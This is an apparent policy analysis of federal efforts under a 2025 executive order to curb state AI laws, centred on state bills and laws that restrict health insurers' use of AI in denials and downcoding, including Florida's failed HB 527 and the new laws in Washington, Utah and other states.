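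About $20 billion in broadband money was still on hold in June, when Arielle Roth, who runs the program as head of the Commerce agency NTIA, promised Congress guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). That averages around $400 million per state, though the shares vary widely. State officials had mixed feelings about a policy notice released around the start of September, and Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that they would have to wait for more guidance on the leftover funds. By the end of the month, senators from both parties were pressing for answers. Commerce had repeatedly missed its own deadlines, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

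California has faced stricter terms over its internet regulations. Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that Newsom had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion grant for building networks, on the condition that California not enforce those regulations for 14 years. A similar condition on AI laws would still apply after insurers had replaced today's software several times.

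The Justice Department has supported lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado and Minnesota. xAI challenged Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which covered decisions on jobs, loans and health care. The legislature then repealed that provision and replaced it with rules on technology that results in "consequential decisions" for consumers, according to Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

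Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but it's hard to say how much. Technology companies had been lobbying hard against the law, and legislators had already delayed it before Trump signed his order.

Fortune wrote in mid-June that the White House had given no indication of having gone to court against a state AI law or withheld money under the order. In the Colorado case, the administration backed a company's lawsuit rather than starting its own, so Fortune's account is consistent with that case only if going to court means starting a suit.

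Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in August in xAI's suit against Minnesota. A statement of interest lets the federal government give its view in someone else's case. The suit concerns Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images.

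The Minnesota filing should worry states with laws on insurers' use of AI. A month earlier, Tyler Thompson, a Denver technology lawyer, had told Stateline that states would turn to narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes and nonconsensual sexual content. Minnesota's ban is such a law, but the Justice Department still sided against it. The White House's assurance about consumer protection laws may therefore do little to protect a state with a popular law on insurance denials.

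### The FTC's proposal on Colorado

On 1 July, nearly four months late, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The FTC argued that users expect an AI system to serve the users' own goals accurately, so secretly steering it toward other goals deceives them. By this reasoning, a state law that requires such steering would conflict with federal law, and the FTC's main example was Colorado. Rozen and Godoy (2026) wrote in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses might be breaking the law.

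Colorado had already repealed the provision that Trump complained about. The FTC objected to the new version too, arguing that it might make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, thinks the argument for preemption is weak. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, and a company can comply with both the Act and Colorado's law by telling users what it has done. The FTC's remaining theory is that federal law overrides a state law that is an "obstacle" to the purposes of Congress, but the courts have narrowed that theory. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

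Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might reply that state laws may pressure developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which would make hidden distortion more likely even if no law requires it. This is a better argument than claiming a direct conflict, but the FTC would need to show that this happens.

None of this extends easily to health insurance. The FTC addressed its proposal to companies that market AI systems, according to the official notice of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An insurer that uses an AI tool to review claims does not market the tool, although the vendor does.

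A vendor selling one of the cost-based models that underestimate Black patients' needs could satisfy California's fairness rule by correcting the model and telling the insurer. The forecast would then be more accurate, and no one would have been deceived. The FTC would have a better case if a state required the vendor to adjust an accurate forecast to equalize results between groups. Human-review rules don't raise this problem because they govern only who makes the decision and don't change the software's output.

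The FTC's proposal has drawn criticism even from people who want preemption. Some of them feared it would harm free speech or doubted it would work, according to *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026). Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline that the proposal's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". Comments closed on 31 July, and there is no sign yet of a final version.

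### Has anyone used the order against an insurer law?

No lawsuit, list or funding decision under the order is known to have named a state law on health insurers' use of AI. Stateline asked the FTC whether it thought any particular state or city laws violated federal law, but the agency did not answer. Colorado's original law is the closest case because it covered health care decisions along with jobs and loans, but the federal government objected to its rules on discrimination. Nobody in the administration seems to have publicly argued that a state cannot require a doctor to review an insurance denial.

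The Justice Department's newest AI group is unlikely to change this. The department launched the Super Intelligence Task Force in November 2026 to keep AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. The group will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. It pursues people who misuse AI and is separate from the older, similarly named AI Litigation Task Force, which exists to sue states that regulate AI.

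State politicians have objected to the order from the start. Within two weeks of the signing, Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, ran a headline calling state insurance legislators "greatly disturbed" by it. In March 2026, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the federal campaign against state AI laws. They are a small fraction of the roughly 4,000 Republicans in state legislatures, but opposing a president of their own party in an election year is politically risky.

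The White House has also tried to influence state bills before they pass, including in Florida and Utah. This may be more effective than suing, since there is no law to challenge in court if a bill fails.

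## Florida: two bills that each passed one chamber

Florida and its governor, Ron DeSantis, were prominent in the dispute of February 2026, but the state has not enacted any limits on insurers' use of AI. The House passed HB 527, a bill on insurance denials, but it died in the Senate. DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", SB 482, died in the House after the Senate passed it.

DeSantis's proposal originally included rules for insurers, but they were gone by the time Senator Tom Leek filed SB 482 in December 2025. That left HB 527 and its Senate companion, SB 202, as the bills that dealt with insurance denials.

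### What HB 527 would have required

HB 527 applied to health maintenance organizations (HMOs), workers' compensation carriers and most other insurers in the state, including home and car insurers. The bill allowed them to use AI to process claims and recommend denials, but not as the sole basis for denying a claim or reducing a payment. It required a "qualified human professional" to make those decisions.

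The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), an analysis by nonpartisan committee staff, explains that this means anyone authorized under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny a claim. The reviewer therefore need not be a doctor. That makes sense for a damaged roof, but it is a weakness in health insurance because a claims adjuster could refuse to pay for treatment on medical grounds and still comply with the bill. Other Florida law might require a physician for some of those decisions, but HB 527 did not.

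The bill was stricter about what the reviewer had to do. Under the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), the text that the House passed, a reviewer whose company had used AI on a claim would have had to:

- analyze the facts of the claim and the terms of the policy independently of the AI
- review the accuracy of the AI's output
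- determine that the policy does not cover the claim, or that the insurer should pay less

Suppose an insurer reviewed the spinal MRI from the earlier example after the scan, and its doctor accepted the program's recommendation to deny coverage in ten seconds without opening the record. The doctor would have skipped the first two steps, so the denial would have been illegal.

The bill might not have helped a patient still waiting for the scan. Its text refers only to "claims" and "claim payments" and does not define either term, so it may not have covered prior authorization. But it should have covered downcoding, which laws limited to medical necessity can miss.

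Insurers would have had to record who made each decision, when, and on what basis, including any information that AI provided. This may have been the most useful part of the bill, because an inspector could have sorted the entries by time and found a reviewer who denied 50 claims in ten seconds. California's and Arizona's laws require no such record, so a hasty review may be harder to prove there.

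Each denial letter would have included contact details and a unique identifier for the reviewer instead of a name. It would also have stated that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. Patients would have learned very little from that statement, because every lawful denial would have included it, whether the insurer had relied heavily on AI or not used it at all.

**Enforcement.** The bill would have let the Office of Insurance Regulation examine insurers and HMOs, and the Department of Financial Services examine workers' compensation carriers. Companies would have had to describe in their claims manuals how they used AI and how they complied with the law. Workers' compensation carriers would have faced fines of up to $2,500 for an unintentional violation and $20,000 for a willful one, with total fines for violations arising from the same action capped at $10,000 and $100,000, respectively.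 The bill set no new fines for other insurers, so regulators would have relied on their existing powers, which include imposing fines, ordering restitution and suspending an insurer's right to do business.

The staff called the bill's cost to companies "indeterminate" and did not estimate how many denials it might prevent.

### How the House changed the bill

*Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), an earlier Florida House of Representatives staff analysis, describes the original bill filed by Representative Hillary Cassel, a Republican lawyer from Dania Beach. The House then amended the bill twice.

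| | As filed, November 2025 | After the first committee, December 2025 | As passed, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Insurers | Insurers, HMOs and workers' compensation carriers | The same |
| Software covered | AI, machine learning and algorithms | The same | AI and machine learning |
| Reviewer's third task | Review other reviewers' claim decisions | Determine that the claim should be denied or the payment reduced | The same |
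| Reviewer in the denial letter | Identified | Unique identifier and contact details | The same |

Two of these changes weakened the bill. The original third task would have had reviewers check one another's work, which might have caught a colleague who approved every recommendation. The final version only required reviewers to reach a conclusion, which they would have to do anyway.

Dropping the word "algorithm" could have mattered even more. The earlier versions defined an algorithm as a mathematical process that uses rules "designed to give prescribed results", which fairly describes the fixed list behind Cigna's PxDx. The remaining definition of AI was broad enough for a regulator to argue that it covered such a list, but an insurer could have replied that legislators had deliberately removed the clearest word for it. If the insurer had won, a person would still have had to make each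 denial, but the duty to analyze the facts independently would not have applied.

### A unanimous House and a silent Senate

The House Insurance & Banking Subcommittee voted 18–0 to approve HB 527 at the bill's first hearing, on 9 December 2025. Insurers opposed it and groups representing hospitals and doctors supported it, according to *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (Saunders, 2025). The opponents, including the Florida Insurance Council and two groups that represent property and auto insurers, warned that the bill could slow claims and argued that the state already had laws on fair claims handling.

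In November, the state's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, had taken a milder position than Cassel. He wanted insurers to disclose their use of AI, submit to audits and keep a person involved who understands the system. He left legislators to decide whether to restrict the technology itself.

The day before the hearing, Trump said he would issue an order to stop states from regulating AI. Cassel answered that such an order would not block her bill, because a decades-old federal law, presumably the McCarran–Ferguson Act, leaves insurance regulation to the states.

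The bill's second committee, Commerce, approved it eleven weeks later, on 26 February 2026. The full House passed it 108–0 on 5 March, according to the Florida Senate's official bill history, *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). The Senate received it that day and sent it to the Rules Committee, where it died when the session ended on 13 March.

Associated Industries of Florida (AIF), a business lobby, opposed the bill. Its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026) argued that more paperwork and manual review would slow claims processing and raise costs for Florida businesses. The concern about speed is weak because the bill would have added work only for denials and reduced payments. Software could still have approved and paid claims without a person.

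AIF had a better point about reductions. Health insurers routinely pay less than the billed amount because they've negotiated lower prices. HB 527 left unclear whether this counted as reducing a payment. If it did, people would have had to handle a huge number of routine bills, although the state could have excluded negotiated discounts through regulations.

The Senate's own version, SB 202, had made even less progress. Senator Jennifer Bradley filed it in October 2025, and Senate leaders referred it to three committees. The bill history in the Florida Senate's *SB 202* (2025) shows no hearing in any of them.

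### What happened to DeSantis's insurance rules

DeSantis announced his AI proposal on 4 December 2025, a week before Trump signed the executive order. *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (Governor's Press Office, 2025) listed three rules for insurers. HB 527 contained most of them, but the text that the Senate passed, *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (Florida Senate, 2026), contained none.

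| Rule DeSantis announced | SB 482 as the Senate passed it | HB 527 as the House passed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot be the sole basis for adjusting or denying a claim | No | Yes, for denials and reduced payments |
| Insurers must give details of how they use AI on claims | No | Yes, in their claims manuals |
| The regulator may inspect the AI model for unfair insurance practices | No | Partly: it may examine insurers' compliance, but the bill doesn't mention the model |

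The long title of SB 482, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), listed no insurance provision when Leek filed the bill on 22 December, so the Senate did not vote to remove the insurance rules. Leek most likely left them out because Bradley and Cassel already had bills on the subject before DeSantis made his announcement. Trump's order came out between the announcement and the filing, so it could have played a part, but most of what Leek kept was at least as likely as the insurance rules to annoy the White House.

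SB 482 mainly concerned chatbots. Children would have needed a parent's consent to open an account with a companion chatbot, which is designed to form a continuing relationship with its user. Chatbots would have had to remind users every hour that they were not talking to a human. The bill also restricted AI in schools, the commercial use of people's likenesses, and government contracts with AI companies from countries such as China. It included a list of a dozen rights, but under the bill's terms the list did not create any new ones.

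The bill might still have affected insurers in small ways. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence technology company" included any business that "implements artificial intelligence technology". An insurer might therefore have had to stop selling identifiable data about people who used its website, and to tell customers when they were chatting with a bot. But the bill would not have changed how insurers decided claims.

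When the dispute became national news in February 2026, the AI Bill of Rights before the legislature had for eight weeks contained no limits on insurance denials.

### The White House and Speaker Perez

Two Senate committees approved SB 482 by votes of 10–0 and 18–0, and the full Senate passed it 35–2 on 4 March. The House never voted on it, and it died on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026).

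A similar House bill, HB 1395, died in a subcommittee. House leaders had sent it to four committees, traditionally a sign that they oppose a bill, according to the News Service of Florida's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation*.

In February, The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the White House had contacted House Speaker Daniel Perez and his staff about opposing the AI Bill of Rights. The report relied on unnamed sources. A White House official told the site that the administration supports AI rules that protect children and called any reporting otherwise "fatally flawed", but did not deny in the quoted statement that the White House had contacted Perez.

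The contact may not have changed Perez's mind. A source close to the House leadership said he already opposed the bill because he thought the federal government should lead on AI. His public statements support this account. In December he said that states should not get involved in national technology policy and that Trump's order treated AI as a matter of national security. In February he said the federal government had "first dibs". By early March he was telling reporters that he shared the White House's view and would not bring up the bill, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

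Perez had other reasons to resist. He had been feuding with DeSantis since he became speaker and began asserting the House's independence from the governor, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). Technology companies were also lobbying against the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association told senators that the bill would increase "compliance burdens without delivering clear safety benefits."

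DeSantis tried again in April by adding AI to a special session on redrawing the state's congressional districts. Senate President Ben Albritton said the new AI bill would be identical to the old one (Caputo, 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*). It would therefore still have left out the insurance rules, and there is no sign that anyone tried to revive HB 527.

The attempt failed on the first day, 28 April. No House member had filed a version of the bill, and Perez said the House would not take up the subject. He told reporters that AI was "bigger than just one state or one part of the country" and that he expected Congress to act soon, according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). The Senate passed the bill anyway, 37–1. Erin Grall, a Republican who thought the bill's protections for parents and children were too weak, cast the only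 vote against it.

DeSantis accused House Republicans of serving a "Big Tech cartel". The week before, Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had endorsed Perez (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). But Perez had taken his position months earlier, so the endorsement was more likely a reward for it than a cause.

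### Did federal pressure kill the insurance bill?

National coverage encouraged the idea that White House pressure had held Florida back. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) used Florida as its main example of Republican states holding back while the White House pressed for a national standard. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that people at a political "choke point", such as Florida's speaker, "get cowed and intimidated".

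Federal pressure plausibly explains part of why SB 482 failed, although Perez seems to have needed little persuading. It does not explain HB 527's failure well. Perez's House passed that bill 108–0 nearly three months after Trump signed the executive order, and after the White House had reportedly contacted him about SB 482, so the House probably did not see the order as a reason to avoid every AI bill.

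The theory fits the Senate even less well. The Senate passed SB 482 on 4 March despite the White House's reported opposition, received HB 527 the next day and let it die, then passed the AI Bill of Rights again in April. Senators afraid of Trump would more likely have passed HB 527 and let SB 482 die, since HB 527 had the stronger legal defense and there is no report that the White House objected to it.

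Bradley's earlier bill, SB 794, would also have required human review of insurance denials. It died in a Senate appropriations committee on 16 June 2025, six months before the order, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 794* (2025).

The Senate's Banking and Insurance Committee approved a version of SB 794 in 2025 but never heard SB 202 in 2026, and Trump signed his order in between. Federal pressure could explain the difference, but so equally could lobbying by insurers, who had more time to organize against the second bill.

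Opposition from insurers and businesses and the short time left in the session probably best explain why the Senate did not act. The House left the Senate only eight days, and a controversial bill can easily die in that time without anyone voting against it. House members may also have found it easy to support a popular bill that they expected the Senate to stop. These explanations are inferences, because no senator is known to have said publicly why the Rules Committee did not take up the bill.

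The House's two decisions can also be reconciled. HB 527 would have set rules for how insurers decide claims, which states have long regulated, while SB 482 would have set rules for how technology companies run their products. A legislator could sincerely want Congress to handle the second and still want Florida to handle the first. The opposition also differed, with insurers and business groups fighting HB 527 and the technology industry fighting SB 482.

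### The 2027 session

The people who blocked or promoted these bills have left or are leaving their posts. Sam Garrison has replaced Perez as speaker, Jim Boyd has replaced Albritton as Senate president, and Governor-elect Byron Donalds will succeed DeSantis in January. All three successors are Republicans. The next regular session begins in March 2027.

Garrison seems more open to state AI laws than he was in the spring. In April he agreed with Perez and hoped the federal government would "take the lead". In November, as the new legislature met, he urged the House to treat AI's dangers as urgent (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*). He and Boyd also listed AI among their priorities for the next two years (Soule, 2026, *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more*).

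This could help a new version of SB 482 more than a new HB 527. The House has already passed HB 527, the insurance bill, with no votes against it, so a friendlier speaker can add little. A new version would also have to pass the Senate under Boyd. The Senate did not pass the bill under Albritton, and there is no sign yet that Boyd has promised to pass it.

Donalds is harder to predict. Trump backed him for governor, and he received $5 million in March from a leading pro-AI political committee, according to Caputo. *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that by August, groups that disagree about how to regulate AI were spending heavily in Florida to influence him. He is probably less likely than DeSantis to defy Trump over chatbots. But he could sign a bill on insurance denials without defying Trump, using Cassel's argument that regulating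 insurance is up to the states.

Donalds's main insurance promise may be a bigger obstacle. He wants to lower the cost of property insurance, according to *With a new governor and new Legislature, what's next* (Soule, 2026). Since HB 527 also covered home insurers, they could argue that requiring a person to review every denied or reduced claim would raise premiums. Legislators could avoid that objection by limiting the next bill to health coverage, as other states have done. They could then also specify that the rules apply to prior authorization and require a doctor to make medical denials.

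## State laws passed in 2026 after the executive order

Florida's bills failed, but by mid-July 2026 eight other states had enacted new limits on insurers' use of AI, not counting Maryland's HB 1563. Republicans run five of them (Alabama, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Utah), and Democrats run Colorado, Illinois and Washington. The White House is not known to have objected to any of these laws, though it helped stop a different AI bill in Utah.

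### Washington: licensed reviewers and a yearly count

Washington's SB 5395 passed the Senate 49–0 and the House 94–0. Governor Bob Ferguson, a Democrat, signed it on 23 March, and most of it took effect on 11 June. The Washington State Medical Association developed the bill with the state hospital association and a surgical group (WSMA, 2026).

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional to deny prior authorization on medical grounds. They must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. California's law uses the same phrase. This requirement would make the ten-second denial of a spinal MRI illegal in Washington too, because the doctor never opened the record.

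The bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, said that "only physicians should have the power to make these determinations", according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). The law is looser and could let a nurse or therapist refuse care if the decision falls within the scope of their license.

Washington's legislators settled a question that California's left open by letting algorithms "process and approve" requests but barring insurers from using them to deny care on medical grounds without human review. The word "algorithms" matters because the act defines AI as software that learns from data, which would exclude a fixed list like Cigna's PxDx. The rules still would not cover Cigna's use of PxDx, because they apply only to prior authorization and Cigna used the list after treatment.

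Under the act, an AI tool may not base its determination solely on a group dataset. Where applicable, it must use the patient's circumstances and clinical history, "including demographic data". Age often matters medically, and data on race could help an insurer correct a biased model, but demographic data could also lead a model to treat some groups worse. The act forbids this if it amounts to illegal discrimination, direct or indirect. The insurance commissioner may audit insurers' policies and procedures for using AI.

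Since 1 October 2026, insurers with at least 1% of the state's health premiums have had to file a yearly report on prior authorization. It must give the number of requests, approvals and denials, and the percentage of denials "aided by artificial intelligence". This improves on Maryland's form, which doesn't cover approvals. Insurers must also report their contractors' decisions separately from their own, which would show the commissioner whether a company's contractors deny more often than its own staff.

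The AI percentage will be as hard to interpret as Maryland's count, because the act does not define "aided" or require insurers to report how many approvals AI aided. The first reports cover the previous plan year, before the law existed, when insurers had little reason to keep count. The commissioner must publish trends in each insurer's requests, approvals and denials, but the act does not clearly require publishing the AI share.

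The act also bars an insurer that has authorized a treatment from later refusing to pay on the grounds that the treatment wasn't medically necessary. If the insurer refuses anyway, the provider can claim interest of 1% a month. This protection will matter more as software approves more requests, because a fast approval is of little use if a claims program can reverse it after the patient has been treated.

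Public employees' plans must follow similar rules. Medicaid managed care companies do not have to yet, but legislators wrote that they intend to include them "as soon as feasible".

### Utah: public figures and independent judgment

Utah's SB 319, sponsored by Senator John Johnson, became law on 19 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), mostly covers prior authorization in general, including deadlines and how long approvals last.

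The Utah law's main limit on software, which does not mention AI, is that anyone who denies prior authorization on medical grounds must exercise "independent medical judgment" and must not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The second phrase is almost identical to one in Arizona's law, so the ten-second MRI denial would be illegal in Utah as well.

The person who makes the first denial might not be a doctor. The act requires that person either to know the patient's condition or to consult a specialist who does, but it does not explicitly require a license. A reviewer who consults a specialist also seems to be exempt from the duty to exercise independent medical judgment, presumably because the specialist supplies it. Yet that reviewer may not rely on the specialist alone, and it is hard to see what else someone without medical knowledge would rely on. If a physician appeals,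 however, only a licensed physician may review the case, or a pharmacist if it concerns a drug.

An insurer that uses AI to review requests must disclose this to the state, every provider in its network and every member, and must post a notice on its website. The notice does not have to explain what the software does or whether it contributed to a particular denial. If nearly every insurer posts the same notice, patients will learn little from it.

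The statistics should be more useful. Each insurer must post its approval and denial counts, how many decisions were appealed, how the appeals ended and how long they took on average. Insurers must also send figures to the state's Insurance Department, which publishes them. SB 319 adds prescription drugs to those figures, which could expand them considerably, given that drugs account for more than half of Maryland's adverse decisions.

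Utah's insurers report combined figures for all services, so a surge in denials of one type of care, such as physical therapy, could go unnoticed. The figures also don't show which denials involved AI. Utah will therefore have the approval figures that Maryland lacks, but not Maryland's count of AI denials. Washington will have both, although its AI figure has the problems described above.

### The Utah bill that the White House opposed

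In the same session, Utah legislators considered HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill would have required developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful AI systems, to publish plans for public safety and child protection and summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected employees who reported safety concerns and set fines of up to $3 million, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

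A House committee supported the bill unanimously. Then, on 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no legal reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that White House officials had also been urging Fiefia for two weeks not to move the bill forward, without offering changes that would make it acceptable.

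Days after the memo, House majority leader Casey Snider moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). In a letter on 3 March, Republican state lawmakers asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Utah's session ended on 6 March without HB 286 passing. SB 319 became law on 19 March.

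The memo was probably the main reason HB 286 failed, because a bill with unanimous committee support rarely stalls within days for no reason. But Utah's Republican leaders also had doubts that made it easier to give way. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that they were wary of regulating how companies develop AI because companies might move abroad. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand federal concerns about a state law that touched on national security. Fiefia had argued that his bill would not interfere with development and would only require companies to explain how they would keep people safe.

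There is no report that the White House opposed SB 319, so its success doesn't show that a state insurance law can survive such opposition. Its success also raises the question of why the White House left the bill alone.

Officials may have missed the bill because neither its title nor its most important limit on software mentions AI. But that doesn't explain why they apparently also ignored Colorado's law, whose official title is about "the use of artificial intelligence in health care".

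SB 319 was also close to existing federal policy. PEHP, which covers Utah's public employees, wrote that the bill was modeled on federal standards for prior authorization in programs such as Medicare and Medicaid (PEHP's *SB 319 Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments*). Those standards concern deadlines more than AI. But Medicare Advantage has a rule on reviewers similar to Utah's, so the White House would have had trouble calling Utah's rule a threat to American AI.

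This is probably because the White House cares most about rules for companies that build AI. It pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to change bills that resembled California's and New York's transparency rules for AI developers, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from April. Sponsors narrowed both bills to chatbots. Senator Ken Yager told a Tennessee committee that he had amended his bill after a phone call that morning. In Utah, Schultz said after the memo that the House would "for sure" move forward with Fiefia's other bill, on companion chatbots.

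There are no reports of similar calls about the insurance bills in Alabama, Georgia, Indiana or Iowa, though Republican legislators there would presumably have taken them just as seriously. If any calls went unreported, they did not stop the bills. AI developers have little at stake in whether an insurer's doctor reads a patient's chart, so the companies with the most influence on federal AI policy had less reason to complain.

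### The other six laws

Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) gives the dates for Alabama and Indiana. BillTrack50 gives the date for Georgia, and HCC Buddy's *New state laws bar AI-only claim downcoding* (2026) gives the date for Illinois. The Iowa entry is based on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

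| State and bill | Became law | In force | Main rule | Disclosure | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama SB 63 | 17 April 2026 | 1 October 2026 | A clinician must make every medical denial of prior authorization | AI use in insurers' written policies; yearly certification to the state | Corrective plan; for repeated patterns, fines up to $5,000 or loss of the right to operate |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | 2 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A clinician must review and approve a medical denial that AI produces | To state agencies: where AI is used and who oversees it | Audit logs; no new penalty |
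| Georgia SB 444 | 5 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI may not issue a denial until a person has conducted a review in which a clinical peer takes part | None | No new penalty |
| Illinois SB 3114 | 10 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | A person must make or review every downcoding decision | Reasons to the doctor, but nothing specific to AI | Department of Insurance, under existing powers |
| Indiana HB 1271 | 4 March 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Software may not be the sole basis for downcoding on medical grounds unless a person reviews the medical record | When AI is used to deny prior authorization or downcode | The insurance department must write rules; no new penalty for insurers |
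| Iowa HF 2635 | Before July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on medical grounds | Nothing specific to AI | Insurers must attest to the reviewer's qualifications |

**Alabama** has the strictest rule on data. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires insurers to certify that their AI "does not rely on a group dataset", while Washington and California only forbid relying *solely* on one. Read literally, Alabama's rule would prohibit any model trained on data from earlier patients, which legislators probably did not intend. The ban would cover forecasting tools like nH Predict and most of the programs that insurers now use to speed up approvals.

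Enforcement is much weaker. An insurer can satisfy the requirements with a signed statement from a company representative, who may reasonably rely on internal policies and outside vendors. So an insurer might comply without testing anything if its vendor says the model is fair. The state can still investigate when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, such as denials that ignored patients' histories. But the maximum fine is $5,000, less than half of what CVS estimated it saved, on average, from each denied inpatient admission. The state can also suspend an insurer's right to operate, which is a more serious threat, though regulators seldom want to close a large health plan.

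Trump had named **Colorado** in his order, but its legislature still passed another AI law, *House Bill 26-1139* (2026). It covers insurers, pharmacy benefit managers, utilization review companies and some organizations that manage mental health care. They must tell the state at which points in a review they use AI, how people oversee it and what qualifications the reviewers have. Regulators should learn much more from this than from Utah's yes-or-no notice, but patients get no notice. Insurers' AI systems must also keep audit logs. If those logs record when each reviewer opened a file and approved a denial, an inspector could spot ten-second reviews, but the act does not specify what the logs must contain.

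Colorado also barred insurers from paying for psychotherapy conducted by an AI system. Legislators had dropped other parts of the bill, including rules for mental health chatbots, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted*.

**Georgia** gives insurers the most freedom. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) expressly allows AI to "participate in decision-making processes". A clinical peer must participate in the review, but the act does not require the peer to make the decision or read the record. AI may not "supersede" the peer's judgment, but if the peer simply clicks "agree", the insurer can say that the software superseded nothing.

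**Iowa** also restricts downgrading, in which an insurer approves a cheaper service than the one the doctor requested. A qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make that decision, and the insurer must attest to that person's qualifications in writing to the provider, though not to the patient.

### Downcoding, and Indiana's rule for doctors

Indiana's and Illinois's laws address downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a simpler visit than the doctor billed. Most earlier laws were not written to address this. For example, a doctor might see a diabetic patient with a sore throat, spend a long time adjusting the patient's medicines, and bill for a complex visit. The insurer's program pays for a simple visit because of the sore throat. The patient has already received care and may never learn of the change, but the doctor loses perhaps $50, or about $50,000 a year at four such visits a day.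 Few practices will spend an hour of staff time contesting $50, so downcoding can be profitable for much the same reason as Cigna's small denials were.

This gave doctors' groups a strong reason to seek new laws. The Indiana State Medical Association backed HB 1271, according to Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026).

The rule on automated tools in the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) has a significant gap because it covers only downcoding "based on medical necessity". In much downcoding, the insurer accepts that the patient needed the visit but says that it was simpler than the doctor claimed. An insurer could argue that it may still leave those decisions to software. The act also lets any "employee or contractor of the insurer" be the reviewer. Silverboard and colleagues wrote that a healthcare professional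 must review the record, but the act does not require one.

A separate Indiana provision does more for the doctor in the example by barring insurers from downcoding a claim based solely on the diagnosis code, whether a person or a program does it. Insurers must also give specific reasons for downcoding and allow doctors at least 180 days to appeal similar claims in batches. A practice that would never appeal over $50 might well do so if a batch of such claims added up to $50,000.

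The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act* covers downcoding for any reason. A person must make or review each decision under the American Medical Association's coding guidelines and consider the information the doctor put on the claim. That person does not have to read the medical record at that stage. If the doctor disputes the decision, someone who has experience providing the service and was not involved in the first decision must review all the pertinent records the insurer has received.

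The Illinois act also applies to Medicaid managed care, which Indiana's downcoding rules exclude. But it doesn't take effect until 2028, and the Department of Insurance cannot issue a binding ruling on whether a particular claim was downcoded correctly.

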